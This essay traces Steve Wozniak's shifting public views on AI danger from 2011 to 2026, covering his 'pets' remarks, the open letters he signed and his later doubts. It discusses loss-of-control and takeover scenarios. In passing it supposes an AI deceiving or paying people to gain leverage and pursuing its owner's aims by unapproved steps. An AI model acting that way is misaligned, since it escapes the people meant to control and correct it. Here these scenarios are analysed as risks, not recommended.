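# Steve Wozniak's changing views on the danger of AI, 2011 to 2026

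## From "pets" to "scary": Wozniak's warnings, 2011 to May 2015

Steve Wozniak (born 1950) is the American electronics engineer who co-founded Apple with Steve Jobs in 1976 and designed its first two computers, the Apple I and the Apple II. Since 2011 he has publicly changed his view of what intelligent machines might do to people more than once. He has predicted that people will become the machines' pets, and at different times he has called that future frightening, called it good, and doubted that it would come. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. In October 2025 he signed a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks.

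Wozniak made his name in hardware and is not an AI researcher. Gizmodo Australia reported that he became an adjunct professor at a Sydney university's Centre for Quantum Computation and Intelligent Systems in 2014, which is his closest academic tie to the field. He has given "thousands of talks and fireside chats", according to Grand Valley State University's profile *Steve Wozniak*. His views on AI survive mostly as short remarks from such events and from interviews, often paraphrased by reporters, and some of them are jokes. His background helps him judge how small a transistor can get, but it gives him no special knowledge of how a superior mind would treat people.

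Two ideas about progress recur in Wozniak's remarks. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often loosely describe it as a doubling of computer speed. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and progress escapes human control. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil is the person best known for predicting it.

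Fears about AI also include both loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them, and misuse, where people use AI to do harm, for example by fraud or impersonation. Wozniak's remarks from 2011 to 2015 are about machines displacing or ruling people, so they are close to loss of control. Misuse became his theme much later. Fortune (2023) reported his worry that AI would help "bad actors" trick others about who they are. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the US nonprofit that organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, was founded in 2014 and first becomes relevant here in early 2015.

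### Androids, dogs and the easy life

Wozniak was already talking about human irrelevance four years before the interview that drew the headlines. He spoke at Michigan State University's commencement on Friday 6 May 2011, according to MSUToday, the university's news service, and received an honorary doctorate there. He told the graduates that every new computer does "our work for us" and so makes people less relevant. "The androids are winning!" he added, and later, "We've created a new species; no question." Van Camp, in *Computers will soon make us irrelevant, Wozniak warns MSU graduates*, called it a warning but also described an upbeat, even joyful speaker who wanted the graduates to help computers learn to speak and write poetry. Wozniak described AI to them as a sort of friend that knows which jokes you like.

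A month later, Wozniak spoke at a business congress on Australia's Gold Coast. Neowin's *Wozniak* reports an audience of over 2,000 and places the talk on a Friday. Oneindia's *Machines to dominate humans in near future* (2011) is datelined Monday 6 June, so the talk was on 3 June. In 9to5Mac's report, which has the longest quotations, Wozniak said "I think we lost the battle to the machines long ago" and that people would become "the pets, the dogs of the house". He gave the same reason as in Michigan, that each new technology takes over work people used to do, but he expected life to be comfortable: "We're just going to have the easy life."

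Neowin reported that in the same talk he conceded the line about machines winning was "partly a joke". The serious part was that people had put machines into their lives that they could no longer remove. Once machines do the high-level thinking, he said, "you can never turn them off". This is a claim about irreversibility, the core of any worry about loss of control, and he based it on people's dependence on machines. Dependence does make a system hard to switch off, as it would a city's electricity, but not impossible, and people can correct a system even when shutting it down would do too much harm. By 22 June, when Wozniak received another honorary degree at Concordia University in Montreal, the line had changed tense to "The androids have already won," in the version that headed The Next Web's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (2011).

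### Doubts about a conscious computer

All of this assumed that machines would come to think, but over the next three years Wozniak was less sure. At a web conference at the Wharton business school in July 2012, he joked that robots were at least 40 years from world domination, McDonnell reported in the school's magazine. Early in 2013, at Georgia Tech, he gave a more considered answer on computers "approaching consciousness". "I used to think that will never happen," he said, because the brain works so differently from a computer and nobody knows how. He now thought that computers would work it out for themselves. The Next Web's *Wozniak on emerging technologies* (2013) quotes him as saying this was "a lot further off" than self-driving cars and then, moments later, "not too far off".

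A year later, at the Apps World conference in San Francisco in February 2014, Wozniak again doubted that people could build a conscious computer. MacDailyNews (2014) quoted his remarks from Paul Krill's account in the trade publication InfoWorld: "We don't understand the brain. How do we make a conscious computer?" In an interview with InfoWorld, he also described companion computers that would help with everyday tasks and be more human than those of the time, though perhaps not conscious.

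This argument is weak, and Wozniak had answered it himself in 2013. Not understanding the brain prevents people from deliberately copying it, but a machine might still find its own method of thinking. His doubt was also about consciousness, and a machine might outthink people at every task without being aware of anything. His 2014 doubt therefore does not strictly contradict his 2015 prediction of faster-thinking machines. But he seldom separated consciousness from thinking ability, and it would be generous to credit him with the distinction.

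### The interview of March 2015

The *Australian Financial Review* published its interview with Wozniak on 23 March 2015. VentureBeat reported that he had long dismissed Kurzweil's idea of a singularity but had now changed his mind. In *Wozniak concerned about AI*, a short post for FLI, Tegmark (2015) attributed the change to recent progress in the field. Given the Georgia Tech answer of 2013, this was at least the second time Wozniak had announced such a change of mind.

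"Computers are going to take over from humans, no question," he told the paper. He agreed with the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk that "the future is scary and very bad for people". He said the devices people build to take care of everything for them would eventually think faster than people do, and then "they'll get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently". The harm he described was humans losing their jobs in management, not machines hating or killing them.

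Wozniak left open what would happen to people afterwards. In the passage that Quartz quoted, he asked whether we would be "the gods", "the family pets" or "ants that get stepped on". He answered, "I don't know about that", and said he would treat his own dog really nicely.

Press accounts differ on whether Wozniak made his own forecast of when AI would surpass human intellect. Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak* attributed to him the suggestion that this could happen in 30 years. Entis (2015), in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, attributed the forecast, for the next few decades, to Kurzweil and said only that Wozniak believed Kurzweil was right. Entis's version fits better with Tegmark's account, in which Wozniak had dismissed the idea of machines overtaking people "within decades" but now took it seriously. The 30-year forecast is probably best attributed to Kurzweil.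 Wozniak gave his own figure of 20 years in Chicago the same week.

He also thought the danger might be avoided if Moore's law ended, because machines might then stop short of human intelligence. Transistors were approaching the size of a single atom, and Quartz explained that going smaller would require engineers to master quantum computing, which nobody had yet done. Quartz objected that a robot need not carry its brain around and could use computers elsewhere through the cloud; more chips can make up for chips that have stopped improving.

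Kurzweil had given a different answer in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), where he argued that Moore's law was only the fifth in a series of technologies to bring exponential growth to computing. He plotted the computation that a dollar buys from the machines of the 1890 US census onwards, and it had risen about a trillion-fold in a century, with no visible effect from the Depression or the world wars. On this view, when transistors stop shrinking, another technology takes over and the growth continues. That is an extrapolation, and the earlier technologies do not guarantee a sixth. But Wozniak's argument has a larger gap, because the limit helps only if it arrives before computers can outthink people, and he did not estimate how much computing that would take.

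### FLI's letter of January 2015

Wozniak also signed an earlier open letter on AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists "Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple" among its prominent signatories. Silicon UK's *Apple Co-Founder Wozniak Predicts AI Will 'Treat Humans As Pets'* (2015), a trade report from June of that year, mentions that he had "famously co-signed" an FLI open letter on AI.

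It is less clear when he signed. FLI announced the letter on 11 January 2015 (Galef 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, named some of the first 70 or so signatories, but not Wozniak. Tegmark did not mention a signature when he welcomed Wozniak to the "growing group" of worried technologists in March. Wozniak had signed by June, possibly only after the interview.

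In any case, the signature is weak evidence that Wozniak feared AI. The letter called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and expressed hopes of ending disease and poverty. It did not call for stopping or slowing anything, although Silicon UK summarised it as an argument that AI development should not go on uncontrolled. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook, who were running two of the leading AI laboratories, also signed it.

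### Chicago, Springfield, Sydney

On Wednesday 25 March, two days after the interview appeared, Wozniak gave a keynote at ProMat and Automate, a pair of industrial trade shows in Chicago. DC Velocity (2015), whose parent company supplied the interviewer on stage, reported that he warned machines would run businesses better than people, who could end up as the "family pet to the machines". Dalton (2015) quoted him directly in *From the editor*, and the tone is different. Wozniak said that machines already look after people, which "makes me think we want to be the family pet", and added, "In 20 years, machines will be thinking faster and better than us."

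Roberts's *The Woz predicts technology with more understanding* (2015) gives the fullest account. It is a set of notes in Wozniak's voice but without quotation marks, so some of the wording may be the reporter's. In the notes, Wozniak takes the 20 years from "some curves" and says computers will not need humans. The thought alarms him, so he looks for a way out and again finds one in the limits of physics. He hopes nobody will build a fully conscious machine. But according to MHL News' *ProMat 2015* (2015), he said in the same keynote that computers with "something like consciousness" would revolutionise education, because every pupil could have one as a teacher.

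On 1 May, Wozniak was more lighthearted when he spoke in Springfield, Massachusetts. "The machines won 200 years ago. We made them too important," he said, according to a local report quoted by MacDailyNews. "That makes us the family pet." The reporter understandably took this as a dismissal of worries about AI. If the machines won 200 years ago, during the Industrial Revolution, people still went on deciding what machines were for over the next two centuries. Winning here meant that people had come to depend on machines, whereas in March it had meant that machines would replace them.

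Later that month, at the World Business Forum in Sydney, Wozniak made probably his best argument of this period. He said in CIO's *Self-programming machines next phase of computer science* that speed alone, even a quadrillion operations a second, does not give a computer a method for solving a problem. People get their methods by learning, which he described as programming oneself, and he said computers were getting closer to doing the same. Machines that can do this "can make themselves better faster than we can". He called it "the turning point" and hoped that computers would "only reach our level". This argument answers his own objection of 2014, since a machine that learns does not need a designer who understands the brain. It also weakens the way out he had seen in March, because a halt in chip speeds is much less of a barrier if learning is what counts.

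Wozniak qualified his warnings again in a press call for a television series that premiered on 1 June. According to Patheos' *'American Genius'*, he said that an intelligence capable of dominating humans would exist in 20 years, but that it would not control "everything that moves for maybe 200 years". He presented this as part of a joke about a future intelligence sending building instructions back to the present, but he drew a real distinction between being cleverer than people and having power over them.

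### The argument in steps

Put together, the remarks of March 2015 amount to something like this:

1. **Delegation:** people keep building machines to do their work, because it makes life easier.
2. **Overtaking:** within a few decades the machines will think faster and better than people.
3. **Displacement:** machines will then run companies more efficiently, and people will lose their place in running them.
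4. **Irreversibility:** nobody will be able to undo this.
5. **Treatment:** the machines will treat people badly.

These claims imply that the future is very bad for people, but the claim about displacement is less developed than it looks. Wozniak said the machines themselves would get rid of the slow humans. It would be more ordinary for owners to replace slow managers because their competitors had done so. People would then still own the companies, and the result would be unemployment with humans in charge at the top. For this to lead to loss of control, competition would have to leave the owners no choice either. That may be true, but Wozniak did not argue it.

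In 2015 Wozniak changed his mind about machines overtaking people, which he now expected to happen soon. That explains his urgency better than his fear. In 2011 he had already imagined machines irreversibly taking over all high-level thinking, and he had predicted an easy life for people. Whether that future is easy or "scary and very bad" depends on how machines treat people, and he never claimed they would treat people badly. He said he didn't know whether people would be gods, pets or ants. His reasons support the worrying conclusion that people would not control their own fate, but they don't show that the result would be "very bad".

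One could object that being a pet is bad even with a kind owner, because a pet has no say in what happens to it. Wozniak came close to this point in 2011, when he said that people were making themselves "less meaningful", but he did not develop it. By March 2015 he was telling an audience in Chicago that people want to be like a well-kept dog. In June he still expected machines to overtake humans, but concluded that they would treat people well.

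## Two different reasons for not being afraid, June 2015 to February 2023

The fear that Wozniak announced in March 2015 lasted about three months. In late June, at the Freescale Technology Forum, a chipmaker's conference in Austin, Texas, he still expected people to end up as pets, but now he liked the idea. "It's actually going to turn out really good for humans," he said, as Snyder reported in *Apple's co-founder* (2015). He no longer feared that computers would replace people, because he thought the machines would be smart enough to "know they have to keep nature", and humans are part of nature. He also thought computers would not be able to replace people for hundreds of years.

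*Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (Griffin, 2015) reports his joke that he had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night on the principle of "do unto others". In ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, Wozniak dates the idea to "a few years ago", which would mean he had the comfortable version of the pet story before he had the fear. His 2011 talk in Australia supports this.

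Wozniak had changed one step of his argument since March, when he did not know how machines would treat people. He now thought intelligence itself would lead them to look after humans.

### Would a smarter machine be kind?

"Have to keep nature" can mean that machines will need nature, or that they ought to preserve it. Wozniak seems to have meant a bit of both. ITPro quotes him as saying that machines smarter than people will "realise they need us". But a machine that does all human work better than humans do has no obvious need of them, though a clever one would surely notice if it did. It also doesn't need nature for food or air. In Chicago three months earlier, according to Roberts's notes, Wozniak had said that computers would not need humans.

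If he meant "ought", his claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at finding means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine the ends. Wozniak's "they'll know" conflates knowing with caring, since a machine could understand ecology better than any biologist, know exactly why people treasure forests, and still cover the land with solar panels to generate power.

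Some philosophers would defend him here because they think that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully grasps one is moved to act on it, so a clever enough mind would become a good one. Both claims are controversial, and people do things every day that they know are wrong. Even if both are true, Wozniak's conclusion follows only if the moral truths require keeping humans comfortable.

A better reply is that Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and we can infer little from it about which ones engineers will build. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and a machine trained that way could well end up caring about people. This is a good reason to doubt that clever machines will have arbitrary goals. But on this account the kindness comes from training, which can go wrong, whereas Wozniak argued that intelligence would be enough.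 At a London conference in October 2016, Bostrom told developers to build a machine so that "it's on our side and wants the same things as we do", according to Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*. Developers wouldn't need that advice if intelligence alone made machines kind.

Even if machines wanted to keep nature, they wouldn't necessarily keep people, or many of them. Conservationists shoot deer to save woodland, and a machine that cared about nature as a whole might cull people for the same reason, because humans do more damage to the rest of nature than any other species.

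The "hundreds of years" is a reason for calm that doesn't depend on kindness. It is also hard to reconcile with the 20 years Wozniak had given in Chicago, unless he was thinking of when machines would control everything, as in the television press call, rather than when they would outthink people.

He was less certain than the cheerful quotations suggest. "If it turned on us, it would surprise us," he said in Griffin's account. He also joked that if the Internet of Things, the network of connected household devices, ever wanted to take over the world, it would send today's computers a message asking them to build it, and people would go along because it makes life nice. This illustrates loss of control better than anything he said in March, because the machines need no force. It also weakens his timescale of hundreds of years, since people who hand over control willingly can do it fast.

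### The weapons letter of July 2015

On 28 July 2015, about a month after the Austin talk, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Wozniak signed it. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against such weapons, lists him among the notable signatories, and The Conversation named him in its report on the letter.

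The letter covers weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The drafters argued that if any major power pushed ahead with such weapons, an arms race would be virtually inevitable. They expected the weapons to be cheap, because unlike nuclear bombs they need no rare materials, and to reach terrorists and dictators sooner or later. The Future of Life Institute hosted the letter, and its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) shows 34,378 signatures.

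The Conversation listed Wozniak with Musk and Hawking as people who had warned about AI, then pointed out that he thought humans would be fine as robots' pets. These views are consistent, because someone can fear AI weapons without fearing a takeover by machines. The letter is mostly about misuse. A quadcopter that kills on a dictator's orders is doing what its owner wants, and it doesn't have to be smarter than people. The drafters thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades", while Wozniak thought a takeover was centuries away. Whether Wozniak reasoned this way is unknown, because the letter gives the drafters' argument, not his.

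### From kind machines to limited ones

In Austin, Wozniak had thought machines would be safe because they would be so intelligent. By October 2016 he had a different reason for not worrying. He told Business Insider that Moore's law would not make machines smart enough to think the way a human does, and that they could not be intuitive enough to ask "what will I do next" and find an approach that might get them there.

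He didn't entirely drop the older view. If machines did somehow become independent thinkers, he said, they would be "partners of humans". So he had two reassurances: machines would either stay too limited to threaten people or become wise enough not to want to. Neither covers a machine that is capable of great harm and indifferent to whether it causes it, a possibility the orthogonality thesis allows for.

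In Seattle in 2017 Wozniak said it would probably be "a couple hundred years" before machines could do everything and run the world, GeekWire reported. He didn't worry about machines becoming people's masters, but he did worry about jobs. "Economics tends to always win," he said, and called that "a real fear".

Wozniak gave the best-known statement of his new view at the Nordic Business Forum in Stockholm on 24 January 2018. "Artificial intelligence doesn't scare me at all," he said, and "I reversed myself", according to excerpts from Catherine Clifford's CNBC report in MacDailyNews' *Woz explains why he no longer agrees with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking*. A longer copy of her report, *Steve Wozniak explains why he used to agree with Elon Musk* (2018), gives his reasons. He said a two-year-old girl sees a dog once "and knows what a dog is forever", while a computer has to see an image over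 and over. He also argued that to override people, machines would have to do every step in society themselves, from digging up ore to making clothes, which would take hundreds of years.

The point about ore has some merit. An AI with no mines, factories or power stations of its own would need the people who run them. But it could direct those people by paying or deceiving them, without replacing them. In Wozniak's own joke about the Internet of Things, people built whatever the machines needed.

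TechRadar (2018) reported that in October, at the software company Splunk's conference in Orlando, he argued that for machines to take over, "every machine would have to talk to every other machine", and that this "isn't going to happen". That condition seems stronger than necessary, since machines that controlled only a few power grids would already have a lot of leverage over people. He also said that an AI system could learn to identify dogs from thousands of pictures and still be unable to distinguish a real dog from one on a poster. At another 2018 event, in San Francisco, he praised neural networks but doubted that machines would have "real thoughts and feelings" in his lifetime, according to Computerworld (2018).

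Wozniak's own account of how his views changed is simpler than the record. He said in Stockholm that Kurzweil's formulas had convinced him, that he spent two years telling audiences machines would be conscious, and that he then changed his mind. This account omits his Austin talk in June 2015, when he was no longer afraid but still believed that machines would surpass people.

### Cars that could not drive themselves

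His scepticism also had a more personal source. Wozniak had bought several Teslas and paid for upgrades because of Elon Musk's promises about self-driving. In October 2019 he told a car-industry conference in Las Vegas that Tesla had "suckered" him in, and that he had given up "a couple of years ago" on autonomous vehicles and many of AI's promises (Eisenstein, 2019, *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he does not expect fully autonomous cars*). He said the car would need "at least the dumbest human behind the wheel" for unusual situations.

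Reports of the same event differ on how firm he was. Finlay (2019), in *Apple's 'Woz' Sees Autonomous Vehicles as Long Way Off*, quotes him as saying "I don't see reaching level five in my lifetime", level five being the industry's term for a car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions. The Mac Observer's *Steve Wozniak 'Given up' on Fully Autonomous Vehicles* reports only that he didn't know whether it would happen. According to the same article, he also said self-driving might work better on stretches of road that are well mapped and clear of refuse, where nothing unusual happens and "there's no road work".

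By February 2023 Wozniak was angrier. He told CNBC that Musk had said the car would drive itself across the country by the end of 2016, and that Tesla had "robbed my family", according to Hetzner (2023), *Apple cofounder Wozniak takes aim at 'dishonest' Elon Musk*. The same month he described the car's faults at a conference in Tampa, Florida, in a talk transcribed in Civo's *Keynote with Steve Wozniak*. He said the car would brake from 75 miles per hour to 25 for no reason on an empty interstate, had jerked towards a truck beside it, and could not read handwritten signs. These are fair complaints about a product, but they are weaker evidence about AI in general because they concern only one company's cars, which the company had oversold.

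### ChatGPT and "humanness"

In Tampa an interviewer asked Wozniak about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, then about two months old. He answered with the history of his own views. He had once imagined a company with no humans opening across the street from Apple and outperforming it. Since "economics always wins", humans would be "left in the dust". In 2015 he had not explained why owners might have no choice about replacing people. The reason, on this argument, is that any firm that kept them would lose to one that didn't.

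Then, he said, his "really brilliant son" convinced him he was wrong. People were just building new technology to help humans, "and we're never gonna let it overtake us anyway". That doesn't answer the argument about the company across the street. If competition forces each firm to go ahead, machines can overtake people even if nobody wants them to. Stopping that would take an agreement or a law that binds all the firms, and Wozniak didn't mention one.

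He also appeared on CNBC that week. He found ChatGPT "pretty impressive" and useful, but said it could make "horrible mistakes by not knowing what humanness is", according to Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak thinks ChatGPT is 'pretty impressive'* (2023). He compared it to driving, where people use their knowledge of humans to guess what other cars are about to do. In Stockholm he had not been scared of machines because they were far from human understanding, but now he gave that gap as the reason they could make horrible mistakes. The same shortcoming can be reassuring or worrying, depending on how much people rely on the machine.

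Press accounts give different days for the remarks. Business Insider puts the ChatGPT interview on Wednesday 8 February and Hetzner puts the Tesla remarks on Thursday, while Prakash (2023), in *Tech leaders from Google search boss Prabhakar Raghavan*, dates the ChatGPT comment to Friday. The date of another quotation is less certain. MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on Artificial Intelligence* posted it on 9 February as coming from the same CNBC programme. Wozniak says that AI would only help humans, that "we would still be in control", and that no machine would think, "What should I do today?" He also used that last question in Tampa, which suggests a recording from 2023. But he had used nearly the same words in 2016, and the quotation mentions neither ChatGPT nor Tesla, so it may come from an older clip. The uncertainty matters little because he expressed the same view in the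 Tampa talk.

### The predictions in 2026

Wozniak was right that Moore's law alone would not produce machines that think like people, but the prospect of chip progress stalling was not a good reason to be unafraid of AI. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better methods have contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

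Wozniak should have seen this coming, because he had known since high school that methods matter more than speed. His first program tried to move a chess knight around the board so that it landed on every square exactly once. He told the audience in Tampa that he had worked out it would need 10^27 years to find all the solutions, so a million steps a second hardly helped. He concluded that a human had to come up with the method.

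Machines now do some of that work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. To finish such a task, an agent has to work out repeatedly what to do next and how to do it, which Wozniak said in 2016 machines could not do. That claim no longer holds, although the agents still fail at more than half of these tasks.

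It is harder to tell whether a machine can ask itself "What should I do today?", and OpenAI's figures don't show this because people chose the tasks. Perhaps no machine yet sets its own aims in the way Wozniak meant. But when someone misuses a machine, that person supplies the aim. A machine can also pursue its owner's aim by steps the owner would never have approved.

He also said in Tampa that a computer "just follows our instructions". ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this claim because it puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Wozniak could have cited that result in his favour. But by November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2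 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% with a custom one (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

The example of the girl and the dog is different. Children probably do still learn from far fewer examples than machines, though a two-year-old who recognises dogs after one look has already spent two years looking at things. Needing many examples makes a machine expensive to train but doesn't limit what it can do once trained.

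Wozniak was partly right about cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets with nobody behind the wheel, so a human driver turned out to be unnecessary there. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). But these cars work only in certain places, so they are not level five. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Road work was the exception Wozniak had made in 2019. His doubt that level five would arrive in his lifetime has not been proved wrong, though it still could be.

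Nobody has refuted his doubt about feelings either. There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything, so progress on benchmarks can't settle the matter. But whether machines have feelings has less to do with danger than he assumed. The harm a machine can do depends on its abilities and on its goals or its user's, and it can have both abilities and goals without feeling anything. A lack of sympathy for people might even make a powerful machine more dangerous. Wozniak said in Tampa that his Tesla had at times "tried to kill me", and he didn't think the car had feelings.

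## Signing the pause letter, March 2023

Wozniak signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) less than two months after telling the audience in Tampa that people would never let machines overtake them. The letter asks whether people should build machines that might replace them. It is dated 22 March and became public on 28 March, judging by Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

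"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The rules would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

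The letter presents the dangers as four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The first question is largely about misuse. The other three are close to what Wozniak feared in March 2015, when he talked about machines getting rid of slow humans.

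Alongside the pause, the drafters wanted developers to work with policymakers on a list of longer-term measures, including new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic, and liability for harm that AI causes. Most of what Wozniak later said he wanted is on this list.

### Fake names and a real one

At first, a name on the letter did not reliably show that the person had signed it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) confirmed to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the signatures of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, were fake. Vice reported that impostors had also signed as Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI stopped displaying new signatures while it checked them. On 31 March, it stated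 in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that all the names at the top of the list were genuine.

Wozniak signed the letter, and he later confirmed it himself. Pringle (2023) reports in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I.* that he told Bloomberg "the people I trust were going in this direction" and that he had wanted to join them. By 5 May, FLI had counted 27,565 signatures.

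### Three interviews in May

The Bloomberg interview took place early in the week of 1 May and is probably the one in Bloomberg's *Apple Co-Founder on AI and Uber CEO on Earnings*. Wozniak said he was "less influenced by things I can read but more by people". He wished the internet's designers had made everyone identifiable, which would have made spam almost impossible, and he wanted a similar chance to think about AI "a little before it's here". He conceded, "We don't really have that chance," but said he wanted to be on the side of responsibility. So he seems to have signed to show where he stood, without much hope of a pause.

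On CNN's morning programme on 2 May, the anchor Poppy Harlow introduced him as worried, and he replied that she had him "a little bit wrong" and that he did not live in fear (CNN, 2023). He said AI would give people who send spam and steal passwords a more powerful tool for "really evil purposes", and mentioned fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice to deceive a mother. Later he admitted to being a little worried, "about people being abused more than anything else".

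Harlow also asked him directly whether Google and its competitors should slow down, and he didn't say yes. He praised Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had just left Google to speak about AI's dangers, and said that there should be regulation and that companies should tell people when AI had generated something. Pringle wrote that Wozniak thinks AI "needs to be slowed down", but the closest he comes to saying this in her quotations is wishing for time to think. The regulation he described to CNN was also milder than a moratorium, which would stop a large part of the labs' work. "It's not like stopping you from doing your business," he said.

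The writer Paris Marx took the CNN interview to mean that people had overstated Wozniak's support for the letter's specific arguments. That impression is fair, but it goes a little beyond the transcript, in which Wozniak corrects Harlow's account of his feelings and never discusses the letter's arguments.

The BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, interviewed Wozniak next, on Monday 8 May (date from Taylor, 2023, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*). The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2023) reported the interview more fully. "A human really has to take the responsibility for what is generated by AI," Wozniak said, and he placed that responsibility on whoever publishes the material. He wanted clear labels on AI content and regulation to hold to account the big technology companies, which "feel they can kind of get away with anything". He also said that "we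 can't stop the technology", though people could learn to spot fraud.

This last remark doesn't necessarily contradict his request that the labs pause, though it sounds odd so soon afterward. A six-month pause in training one class of model wouldn't stop the technology, and people often ask for things they don't expect to get. But the remark does suggest that he cared more about another part of the letter.

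Wozniak's reasons overlap with the letter's on deception, labelling and responsibility, but differ on whether machines will replace people. He told the BBC that AI wouldn't replace people, because it lacks emotion, and on CNN he asked, "does A.I. cry?" This is a poor reason, because a company can replace its bookkeepers with software that has no emotions.

### Would a pause have reduced fraud?

Wozniak was right that AI would help fraudsters, but the pause would have done little to prevent this. FLI stated in its FAQs that the pause did not cover systems already on the market, so fraudsters could have kept using ChatGPT or GPT-4 to write convincing bank letters throughout the six months. Criminals were also already imitating voices, as Wozniak told CNN, so they did not need anything more powerful than GPT-4 for that.

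A pause might still have helped indirectly, by giving governments time to prepare for the next generation of models. Rules take time to write, and lawmakers face different problems with each new generation. According to Vice, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed the letter, told reporters that governments and other bodies needed the six months to understand, audit and verify the systems. Governments could have used the time to require labels on synthetic material, decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, and introduce identity checks for people who send messages or open accounts.

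There are two problems with this. FLI conceded in its FAQs that work on its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and lawmakers can write a rule about labels without the labs pausing first. A pause would have made the work easier and might have created some political pressure to do it, but most of the benefit would have come from the rules.

The rules also differ in how much they would do against fraud. A label depends on the honesty of whoever makes or publishes the material, and a fraudster will avoid it or remove it. "You cannot regulate bad people very well," Wozniak told CNN. Identity checks are more promising because they work whatever tool the fraudster uses. A perfectly written message from a false bank fails if the recipient can see that the bank didn't send it. But a system that can always identify everyone also identifies dissidents and whistleblowers,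 a problem Wozniak didn't go into. Still, his remark about the internet's missing protocols was a better proposal against fraud than the pause he had endorsed.

### Signing on trust

Wozniak isn't an AI researcher, and it is often sensible to defer to people who know more. FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. If Wozniak was relying on people like them, he chose good judges of the subject. It isn't clear from the Bloomberg quotations whom he meant, but it probably wasn't Elon Musk, whom the press kept mentioning alongside him. Wozniak told CNN that he had never met Musk, and then complained about his Teslas, as he had on CNBC in February.

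It is harder to defer to experts when they disagree. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Bengio signed the letter, and LeCun opposed it. Hinton, the one expert Wozniak praised by name on CNN, was alarmed about AI but against a pause. He told CNN that he hadn't signed "because if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*). Trust in experts could therefore justify Wozniak's concern much more easily than his support for a pause.

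Signing on trust also makes a signature weaker evidence of a letter's merits. If Wozniak signed because people he trusted had signed, his signature adds almost nothing to the evidence theirs already provided.

He was not the only signatory with reservations or unusual reasons. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. The sample is small and self-selected, so it can't show how common such reasons were among the thousands who signed later.

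Many of these people had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Wozniak's signature served that purpose however he had come to sign. Fortune named him and Musk in the opening sentence of its 29 March report, ahead of any AI researcher. But a reader would naturally take a famous engineer's signature as his judgement as an engineer, though Wozniak was candid about his reason for signing when Bloomberg asked.

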